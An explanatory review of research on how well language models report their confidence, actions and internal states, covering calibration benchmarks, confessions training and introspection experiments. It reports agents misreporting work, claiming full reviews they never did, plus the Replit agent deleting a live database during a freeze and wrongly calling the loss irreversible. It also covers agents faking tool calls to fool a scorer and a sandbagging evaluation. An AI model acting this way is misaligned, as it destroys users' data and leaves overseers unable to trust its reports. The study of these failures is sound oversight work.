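Models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models dating from mid-2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. On easy science and reading questions, however, nearly all of them were underconfident.

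To vary difficulty without changing the topic, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to say how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables gave the real probability. The table below compares the easiest and hardest versions with a much harder task from Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*

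| Task | Average stated confidence | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Age at death, within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| Age at death, within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Solving open problems in mathematics | 61.7% | 10.3% |

People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Difficulty changes accuracy more than it changes confidence, so confidence is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. A test that mixes the two can therefore make a model look well calibrated overall, because the errors offset each other in the average.

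Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models did much better than other models on the age questions. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others, and their confidence correlated with the real probabilities at 0.94, compared with 0.48. The task suits a model that can work out a probability step by step, and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

In the mathematics study, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Khaitan and colleagues removed those that already had solutions or had no clear true-or-false form, which left 87. The model solved nine: 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. Its ECE was 0.513, but its AUROC was 0.714, so the scores helped to rank the problems.

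This is the newest model in any of these tests, but the way the problems were selected makes it look more overconfident than it is. A model that selects problems it rates as solvable will select many whose difficulty it has underestimated. The AUROC is also a rough estimate because it is based on nine successes, some of which came from applying the same argument to linked problems.

Results on ordinary multiple-choice questions vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models 200 unpublished questions on spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, words at particular places in well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite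 had the worst, at 0.367.

Five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing among the four options and always stating 25%. This does not by itself show that they are miscalibrated, because a model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. But a calibrated model's expected score is never worse than 0.25, so Flash-Lite's result does show serious miscalibration.

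Stated confidence can also be uninformative or misleading on an unusual task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could tell which answer came from a teenager. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence varied widely between models, so a high figure mostly reflected which model had produced it.

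### What changes the number

Small changes in wording usually make little difference. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two similar requests for a score between 0 and 1 on 100 questions. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, the scores from the two requests correlated at 0.84 to 0.88.

Changing the form of the question matters much more. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a score from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a bet in which a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and a pass earned nothing. Correlations between the three ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. They were low partly because the scores hardly varied, with 13,121 of the 15,000 at 90 or higher.

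The model's bets also contradicted its stated confidence. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two, so answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. A model that is 90% sure should therefore always answer, but this one passed in 26.8% of the cases where it stated a confidence of 90 or more.

Chat models are also significantly more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested this by putting the same answer in either the model's side of the conversation or the user's.

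OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed that training a raw text predictor to be an assistant can hurt its calibration even as its accuracy improves. One reason is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model optimised for them should always guess.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers has a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this training raised Qwen3-8B's calibration error on competition mathematics from 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) suggests that this happens because nearly all the reasoning a model samples ends with a high probability on its final decision, so training has almost no examples of justified doubt to reinforce.

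This seems to conflict with reasoning models' good results on the age questions, but the two studies made different comparisons. Michael and colleagues compared the stated confidence of different finished models, which also differ in size and training. The Qwen experiment followed one small model before and after a single kind of training. Reasoning before stating a number may help even if the training that produced the reasoning does some harm.

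### Which signal separates right answers from wrong ones?

Token probability often ranks answers better than stated confidence does, at least in models that answer without a chain of thought. The table gives AUROC for three comparisons.

| Study | Stated confidence | Token probability | Answer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The First Token Knows* (2026), three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.700 | 0.820 | 0.793 |
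| Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, four larger models | 0.51–0.68 | 0.62–0.80 | – |
| Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.702 | 0.568 or 0.757 | – |

Kim and Kang report two figures for token probability because they measured it in two ways for the same answers. Token probability ranked the answers worse than stated confidence did when they placed each answer after the bare question, but better when they placed it after the prompt that had produced it. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about which signal to prefer. A product would normally read the probability as the model writes its answer, so the higher figure is more relevant.

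There is less evidence that agreement indicates correctness on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with the other signals for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions and 50 competition mathematics problems. Agreement had the highest correlation with correctness on the science questions, but it was only 0.31, and the sample was too small to establish a difference between the signals. No signal was reliable enough to be used alone for deciding when the model should decline to answer.

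When a model says it is "90% sure", that may be closer to "I would stand by this answer" than to a probability of being right. Kumaran, at Google DeepMind, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then later showed them their answer and had them either commit to it or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The part of stated confidence not shared with token probability still predicted the decision but was almost unrelated to correctness. Some agreement between the rating and the decision is unsurprising because the same model produced both, but that would not explain why token probability showed no similar gap between predicting the decision and predicting correctness.

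### Acting on confidence without reporting it

A model might have a useful internal signal of how likely it is to be right but be bad at putting it into words. Ackerman tested for such a signal in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026), using two games modelled on animal experiments. Animals cannot report their confidence, but they can decline a test they expect to fail.

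In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a simulated teammate did on 50 earlier questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. A model with a usable sense of its own confidence should keep the questions it can answer and delegate the rest. Ackerman could check whether models did this because he had already recorded which questions each one got right without a teammate.

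Models can also play well by noticing that a question looks hard. Ackerman therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely a model's choices followed its earlier results after removing the influence of cues such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest correlation was 0.3, and few models showed an effect on all four sets. When he used the spread of the model's token probabilities instead of its earlier results, the best model reached nearly 0.5, which still leaves about three-quarters of the remaining variation in its choices unexplained.

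The surface cues often influenced the choices as much as the internal signal did, and sometimes they misled the models. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team ever scored higher than both the model and its teammate would have alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. OpenAI's models were mostly reluctant to delegate.

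The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict which answer it would give. Ackerman showed the model a question it had answered before, without showing its answer. He told it that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one, so it had to predict its first choice to avoid repeating it. Because any new prompt changes some answers, he compared the results with a version in which he told the model only that its answer had been lost in transmission.

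Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. Some may have done so without anticipating anything, for example by answering more randomly. Ackerman could rule out the other explanations he considered on both sets of questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. These were not the best models at delegating, so the two abilities seem to be separate.

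Newer models generally did better at both games, and the newest he tested date from August 2025, so current models may do better still. There is also evidence that the signal affects behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B declined to answer less often when they pushed its activations towards high confidence, and more often when they pushed them towards low confidence.

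However, the signal may contain little information about the particular model. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. After adjusting for some models being stronger overall, they found that when one model answered yes and another answered no, this gave almost no indication of which would do better. On factual questions, the models seemed to share an estimate of difficulty and to differ mainly in how readily they answered yes. Ackerman did not control for which questions other language models find hard, so his partial correlations could partly reflect this shared estimate. A product can still use a shared estimate to identify risky answers, but it is a poor basis for sending each question to the model that reports the most confidence.

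### When a product can use a confidence score

The score has to separate right answers from wrong ones on the product's own tasks. If answers given at 95% confidence are right no more often than those given at 60%, no adjustment will help. If they are right more often but the numbers are too high, a team can recalibrate the score by replacing each stated level with the share of answers at that level that were right, so the support assistant's 95% would become 80%. This leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, as Kumaran and colleagues point out about a similar correction to token probabilities.

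A public benchmark is no substitute, because models tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones (the hard-easy effect). A correction based on the 20-year age questions would raise a model's confidence even on the one-year questions, where it should be lowered. A product that handles both simple and difficult requests may need a separate correction for each.

The correction also needs enough graded answers at every confidence level. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved three of the eight conjectures it had rated in the 80s, or 37.5%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 69%. Stated scores also tend to cluster on a few values, which limits where a team can set a cut-off. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), 92% of Qwen3-32B's scores fell on five numbers.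 Averaging the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, spread the scores out and slightly improved how well they ranked correct answers above incorrect ones.

A team has to repeat the measurement whenever it changes the model, the reasoning setting or the form of the confidence question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, had a worse Brier score than the older Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, so a correction fitted at one setting may not suit the other.

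## Can an agent's account of its own actions and abilities be trusted?

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as commands that open a file or query a database. The software around the model executes each call and can save it along with the result. A team can therefore usually check an agent's claims about its actions, tools and settings against information outside the model. It can check "I ran the tests and they passed" against the record of a single run, whereas it needs many graded answers to learn how often the model's "90% sure" answers are correct.

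### Replit's database and Grok's suspension

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze on all changes. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked.

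The agent made all these statements with the same confidence. It was right about the deletion, which Lemkin could confirm by looking at the database, and wrong about the rollback, which he could test by trying one. Nobody can check whether it "panicked", which is what a person might well write after such a mistake. The Stack quotes a passage, apparently from Replit's documentation, saying that a rollback includes "any database changes", so the agent would have found its error by looking this up.

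Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also gave unreliable accounts of its own suspension. X, Musk's social network, briefly suspended Grok's account on 11 August 2025. That day Grok posted that the story of its suspension was untrue and "likely misinformation", as Gizmodo shows. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) lists the reasons Grok gave users after its return, including its statements about Gaza, technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct and wrong answers that users had flagged. Grok also told an AFP reporter that xAI had loosened its filters in July and had since adjusted its settings.

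Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". X gave no official explanation, so outsiders can't tell which of Grok's reasons was right, if any. Musk's account also comes from an interested party.

xAI had used a better method a month earlier, when it investigated a series of offensive posts by Grok. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the company says it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" on Grok's instructions. An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. This led xAI to three passages, including one that told Grok to reply "just like a human". It is the same reasoning as in a counterfactual test, and it doesn't depend on Grok's explanation.

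### Missing records, old training data and leading questions

A social network decides whether to suspend an account in its own systems. Unless someone adds the record of that decision to the conversation, a model has to guess, and its guess reads as fluently as a fact.

The model's training data is also older than the product, because companies build products on a model after it is trained and then keep changing them. The data may contain a lot about databases in general but nothing about a rollback feature that a company added last month. This is one possible explanation of the Replit agent's mistake, since deleting a database without a backup is often irreversible.

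The wording of a question can also lead a model to give a false account of what it did. In new conversations reported on the blog AI Weirdness, ChatGPT apologised on request for advice it had never given, including recommending a giraffe as chief executive and saying that three beans were a fair price for a cow. It also accepted a realistic but false accusation that it had told the user to plant radishes too late. It explained that it had given generic timing better suited to tomatoes and promised to tailor its advice in future, although this promise would not affect later conversations.

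A model's apology or explanation is therefore poor evidence that it did what the user accuses it of. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent's claim that it had deleted a database. Challenging the agent helps if someone then tests the claim, but much less if he only asks the agent whether it is sure.

### How often do agents claim work they did not do?

Missing information can't explain every false report, because an agent that has just finished a task usually still has its tool calls in its context. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents correctly describe work they have just done. They gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as auditing a billing service's code for security problems, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. Each set of files was small enough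 for every model to process at once. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks.

A program then checked the tool calls and counted a file as covered if the model had received even one line unique to that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, compared the agents' reports with the list of covered files. Of the reports on incomplete reviews, 52.8% claimed a full review, 27.5% did not mention the gap and 19.6% disclosed it. The table shows six of the models, and its last three columns give shares of the incomplete runs.

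| Model | Runs that missed a file | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |

Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim, but about two-thirds of its reports on incomplete reviews let the reader assume it had looked at everything. A team that checked only for false claims would rank it first in this table.

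The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents missed 58.2% of them in runs where they falsely claimed a full review, compared with 32.4% in runs where they covered every file. They missed even more, 76.8%, in runs where they disclosed the gap, but their readers knew that the review was partial.

Delegating work did not make the agent's reports more honest. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, additional agents that take on part of a task. Requiring them made complete reviews more common. But when a review was still incomplete, the report failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A main agent that delegates must also rely on other agents' self-reports. In its system card for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, Anthropic concedes that the model "can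 relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

These rates apply to demanding tasks. Simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims, so the researchers used larger sets and spread the evidence for each defect across several files. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' reports on ordinary work contain false or unsupported claims. It used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and checked 435 work reports, each from a different randomly chosen session, against the earlier conversation and tool records. Of these reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained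 three or more. Most of the reports probably came from Claude models, which produced 94.9% of the labelled responses in SWE-chat, according to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026).

That study covers 20,574 sessions from several sources. Smyth and colleagues note that inaccurate self-reports make up 22.58% of the problems it found. This is a share of problems, not of sessions, and it includes only problems that developers raised in the conversation, so it leaves out false claims that nobody noticed.

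### Real work, wrong conclusion

Agents in SWE-chat seldom reported work they had not done at all. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, and found that 69.3% overstated what the agent's work had achieved. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Another pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check behind that report was of the previous version.

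A quick look at the logs would support both reports, because the tests did pass and the service was healthy. To catch the errors, someone has to check that the logs cover the same version, place and conditions as the claim. In a third case, an agent started a rebuilt plug-in with a simulated client and told the user that it should start normally. The plug-in froze as soon as the user tried it with the real program.

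A model may also apologise for a mistake it didn't make, so a withdrawn claim may still be true. Yang and colleagues therefore checked the withdrawn claims against the records and left another 56 unclassified because the records were inconclusive. They also used GPT-6 Astra to build a checker that compares each claim in a report with the records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in the randomly chosen reports, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60% when it had the same records but was simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

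Any such check assumes that the record is genuine, so a log is good evidence only if the agent cannot write to it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents expected the test's scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. METR, an evaluation organisation cited by Smyth and colleagues, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

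### Training that rewards the appearance of success

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for why an agent would misreport work that its own context records. The first is that the people or programs grading answers during training reward a convincing summary without checking the work. A report that discloses a gap may then score lower than one that claims to be complete. The second is that the training tasks were easy enough that the agent always did what it reported. Training therefore included no cases where the agent claimed to have finished a task but hadn't, and such cases appeared only when it was given longer or more tedious work.

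The experiment can't show which explanation is right, or whether training is the cause at all. OpenAI has provided some evidence for the first explanation. It attributed false claims by its model o3 about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It says it reduced the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet in Smyth and colleagues' test they claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in only 6.4%. The training may still have helped, since nobody knows what the rates would have been without it. But a model trained to admit that a task is impossible doesn't seem to reliably admit that it left a possible one unfinished. Another possible remedy is a confession, a second output trained only for honesty.

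Newer models may report their actions and abilities more accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests that OpenAI ran itself. The first measures how often a model's final message on a coding task misrepresents its actions, tool access, checks or continuing background work. GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The second gives the model a task that normally requires a web search, but without a working search tool. Sol failed to acknowledge that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra.

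OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage dishonesty. The results are therefore better evidence of an improvement between two models than of how often either one misreports ordinary work. Developers also report unflattering results. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the card for an earlier model, lists an instance of Claude saying it was monitoring proposed code changes when it wasn't.

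### Version, tools, memory and data use

Users also ask a chatbot which model it is, what it remembers and whether the company trains on their conversations. Researchers seem to have tested these answers much less than claims about finished work, but models have the same trouble with both. If nobody has told a model its name, it has to infer one from training data that mostly describes older models. A model also can't find out by examining itself whether a company keeps a conversation, because that depends on the company's policies and the user's settings.

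Such answers become more dependable when the product supplies the facts. Many products do this in a system prompt, a set of instructions the developer places before the conversation. In May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up a false claim of "white genocide" in South Africa. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that Grok said it had been "instructed" to promote the claim. xAI later blamed an "unauthorized modification", which is consistent with Grok's answer. Grok could have been reading the instruction from its prompt. But when someone asked who had changed the prompt, Grok named Musk as the "most likely" person, and a prompt would not normally contain that information.

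Users could check Grok's instructions without relying on its account of them, because xAI left its system prompts open for review. Fortune (2025) reported in February that users had found an instruction in the prompts for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

| Question | What the product can supply |
|---|---|
| Which model and version are you? | The name and version, filled in by the software that selects the model |
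| Which tools can you use? | The list of tools for this session and the result of a test call |
| What did I tell you last week? | Saved notes or a search of past conversations |
| Will you train on this conversation? | The current privacy policy and this user's settings |
| Can you undo this change? | The current documentation and a trial on a copy |

Information given to a model helps only if it is current and the model uses it. If a developer types a version number into the prompt and later switches models, the new model will probably repeat the old number. The incomplete file reviews also suggest that a short fact the model can copy is more reliable than an answer it has to piece together from dozens of tool results.

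Questions about ability are harder, because a list of tools doesn't show how well the model uses them. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, for example, greatly overestimated how many of its chosen conjectures it could settle. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Oppenheimer suggests that a chatbot might judge its abilities better after thousands or millions of trials. A model that starts each session without a record of its past attempts can't learn from them. A team that has measured the model's success rate on a task can put that figure in the prompt, so the model can report it instead of making a forecast.

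## Can training make self-reports more accurate?

Ordinary training rarely compares a model's self-reports with what the model did, so some researchers have added training that does. They have rewarded models for reporting where an answer fell short, for identifying what changed an answer and for describing their own activations. Scores have risen in each case, often by a lot. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model has better access to its own workings. It may have learned to handle one kind of question about itself and still be unreliable on the rest.

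### Confessions: a separate reward for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, a second output with a fixed structure. In it, the model lists every instruction, constraint and objective its answer should have met, including implicit ones. It then assesses whether the answer met each one and notes any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

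During training, a separate grading model scores the confession on how complete and accurate it is. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a coding test can therefore keep the reward for passing and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

The model might also learn to fool the grader of its confessions. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), who helped develop the method, argue that this is unlikely because admitting a fault is easier than defending a lie. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance, so cheating earns more reward on average. Denying the cheat in the confession might again fool the grader half the time, so admitting it and showing how it worked earns more as long as the grader accepts an honest confession more than half the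 time. The grader probably will, because checking a fault the model has pointed out is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

OpenAI tested this argument with a grader that was bad at counting. One user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its chain of thought that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, it marked the word-count instruction as not met and wrote that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

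As training went on, the model learned to exploit the grader, which became less accurate at detecting answers that broke the rules. The accuracy of the model's confessions about those answers rose to nearly 100%, even though the same weak grader scored the confessions. This supports the argument, but word counts are a favourable case. The model in the example had already written that its counts might be wrong, and anyone told which sentence was miscounted can check it.

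### How often did the model confess?

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI seems to define this as a share of all responses, including those with nothing to confess, so the share of misbehaviour that the model failed to confess is probably higher.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of OpenAI's paper, reports results for five tests of hallucination, in which a model states invented facts. The model hallucinated and confessed in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without confessing in 2.9%, so it failed to confess about 7% of its hallucinations. In another 11% of cases, it confessed to a hallucination that had not happened, which is about a fifth of the answers without one. The 7% and the one-fifth are approximate because the published figures add up to only 95.3%.

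The results also varied between tests. The 12 evaluations included jailbreaks and an impossible coding task. When the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of them and less than half the time in the other. The average rate of unconfessed misbehaviour can be low despite such a result if the model seldom misbehaves on that test.

In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the objective it had failed, where before it might have said it was unsure. Training changed little when the model hadn't misbehaved, because it rarely made false confessions even before this training.

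On one evaluation, however, the confessions seemed to get worse. The evaluation tested for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, by telling the model that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

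OpenAI says that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its mistake. A model that has the wrong date for a battle will not confess to the error, so training for honesty helps least with errors that a model cannot detect.

A confession also answers only what the request asks, so a model might respond honestly to every item and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about, as Barak and colleagues note. A chain of thought is more likely to reveal such a problem because it has no fixed structure. When they had a second model detect whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, it often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. They point out that these tests suit confessions poorly, since following a hint may not break any instruction.

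It is also unclear how much self-knowledge a confession involves. The model could draw on the stored attention data from its answer, but it could also reread the answer and check it against the instructions. Barak and colleagues had not yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's. Confessions worked even when the model had answered without a chain of thought, so they don't depend on written reasoning. That result fits either explanation.

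### Rewarding explanations that name an influence

Cheah and colleagues trained models to disclose what influenced their answers. They based the reward on Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an inserted factor changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. For each question, they compared the model's answers with and without the factor, then had the model write 16 explanations. They rewarded an explanation if it mentioned a factor that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. The factor had changed the answer in half of the training questions, so a model could not do well by always or never mentioning it.

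They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on one of two kinds of factor, either a random word, such as "secretly", or an opinion that always favoured a wrong option, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C". The table shows Phi-CCT before and after training.

| Model and training | Same factor, familiar datasets | Same factor, new datasets | Other factor, familiar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0.05 → 0.18 |
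| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 | 0.21 → 0.21 |
| Llama, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 | 0.04 → 0.06 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.06 → 0.07 |

On familiar datasets, the best result was 0.664. The training clearly carried over well to new datasets only for Qwen and opinions, although Cheah and colleagues conclude that it does so more generally. After training on random words, both models scored below 0.1 on new datasets. Training on one kind of factor had almost no effect on scores for the other, except that Llama's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The paper's results table shows that rise after training on opinions and testing on random words, but its text describes the reverse.

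Opinions may have worked better because they allow a shortcut. The model sees its answer before explaining it. If the teacher favoured C and the model answered C, the opinion probably changed the answer, so a model could do well by mentioning the opinion whenever the two match. An outside reader could apply the same rule. A random word like "secretly" doesn't point to a particular option, so it doesn't allow this shortcut, and the gains for random words mostly disappeared on new datasets. The disclosures about opinions would still be useful to a reader, but they are weak evidence that the model learned to examine its reasons.

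Cheah and colleagues also tried supervised training, in which a model learns from correct examples. They trained the models to say yes or no when asked whether the inserted factor had changed their answer. The correlation between these responses and the truth rose from near zero to above 0.5 on the kind of factor used in training. But when asked to explain an answer, the same models still struggled to name the factor and often wrote that it had not affected their decision. So a model can learn to detect an influence when asked about it directly and still leave it out of its explanations.

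### Training models to report internal states

Lindsey tested introspection by artificially changing a model's activations to inject a concept. Before training, open models miss most of these injections. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to detect and name injected concepts. They used vectors for 500 concepts and mixed in trials with no injection, with random noise, and with prompts that suggested the wrong concept. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept in 71.2% of trials. None of the seven models reported an injection when there was none. Llama 3 8B improved much less and detected only 43.3% of injections.

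The training also damaged other abilities, although half of the examples were ordinary instructions meant to prevent this. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on the MMLU exam questions and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of a set of harmful requests, up from 1%. Applying the training's changes to Gemma at 90% strength recovered some of the lost ability without reducing detection. Detecting an injection did not help the models resist it. In all five models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested for this, injections designed to produce a wrong answer succeeded more often after training.

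In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the results of experiments on their own processing. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to say whether removing a hint from a question would change its answer, and what the new answer would be. It got both parts right 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% after. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, reached 58.1%. Qwen's 25-point lead is much larger than the advantage Mayne and colleagues found for models' ordinary explanations.

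However, the explaining model in this experiment is a trained copy describing the original Qwen, and it could be simulating Qwen's answers instead of inspecting anything. Binder and colleagues' experiments have the same problem. Singh and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for this kind of advantage, which is that a model already works with its own representations, while another model must learn to translate them. One of Li and colleagues' results partly supports this. When they trained the much larger Llama 3.1 70B to describe what features inside the 8B model respond to, it scored 12 points below the 8B model. When they first trained a layer to translate between the two models' activations, the gap shrank to 2 points, although it remained large on other tests.

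In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to report how much each factor counts in a decision, which is closer to what users ask about. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini random preferences by training them on the choices of 100 invented shoppers. For example, a shopper choosing between flats might care a lot about high ceilings and dislike natural light. The training data included the choices but not the weight given to each factor. When the researchers asked for these weights in a new conversation, the models' reports correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Reports from the original models, which had not learned the preferences, correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01.

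The researchers then trained each model on correct reports for 50 shoppers and tested it on the other 50. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, which were not in the conversation, or from common sense, since the weights were random. But some of the gain may have come from learning how to use the −100 to 100 scale.

### A narrow skill or general self-knowledge?

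Singh and colleagues study models without this kind of training because they worry that fine-tuning may add a mechanism for one task without changing the model's general ability to introspect. A trained report could be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Suppose a neuron is very active when the model reads the name of a city. The model could learn to report a high value for "Paris" because it recognises the word, without using the neuron's activation.

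Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained small models to report internal values such as the activation of one neuron at one word. After ordinary supervised training, the reports closely matched the real values on new text. But when they overwrote a value while the model was running, the reports often failed to change with it. Reports on neurons in late layers were mostly no better than chance, though reports on some neurons in early layers still followed the new value well.

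Tang and colleagues then also overwrote values during training and rewarded the model for reporting the new ones. This fixed most of the problem and made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. Even when the reports depended on the internal state, though, the skill was narrow. It carried over to other positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers missing from the training. The main results come from models with 1 or 2 billion parameters, so larger models may generalise better.

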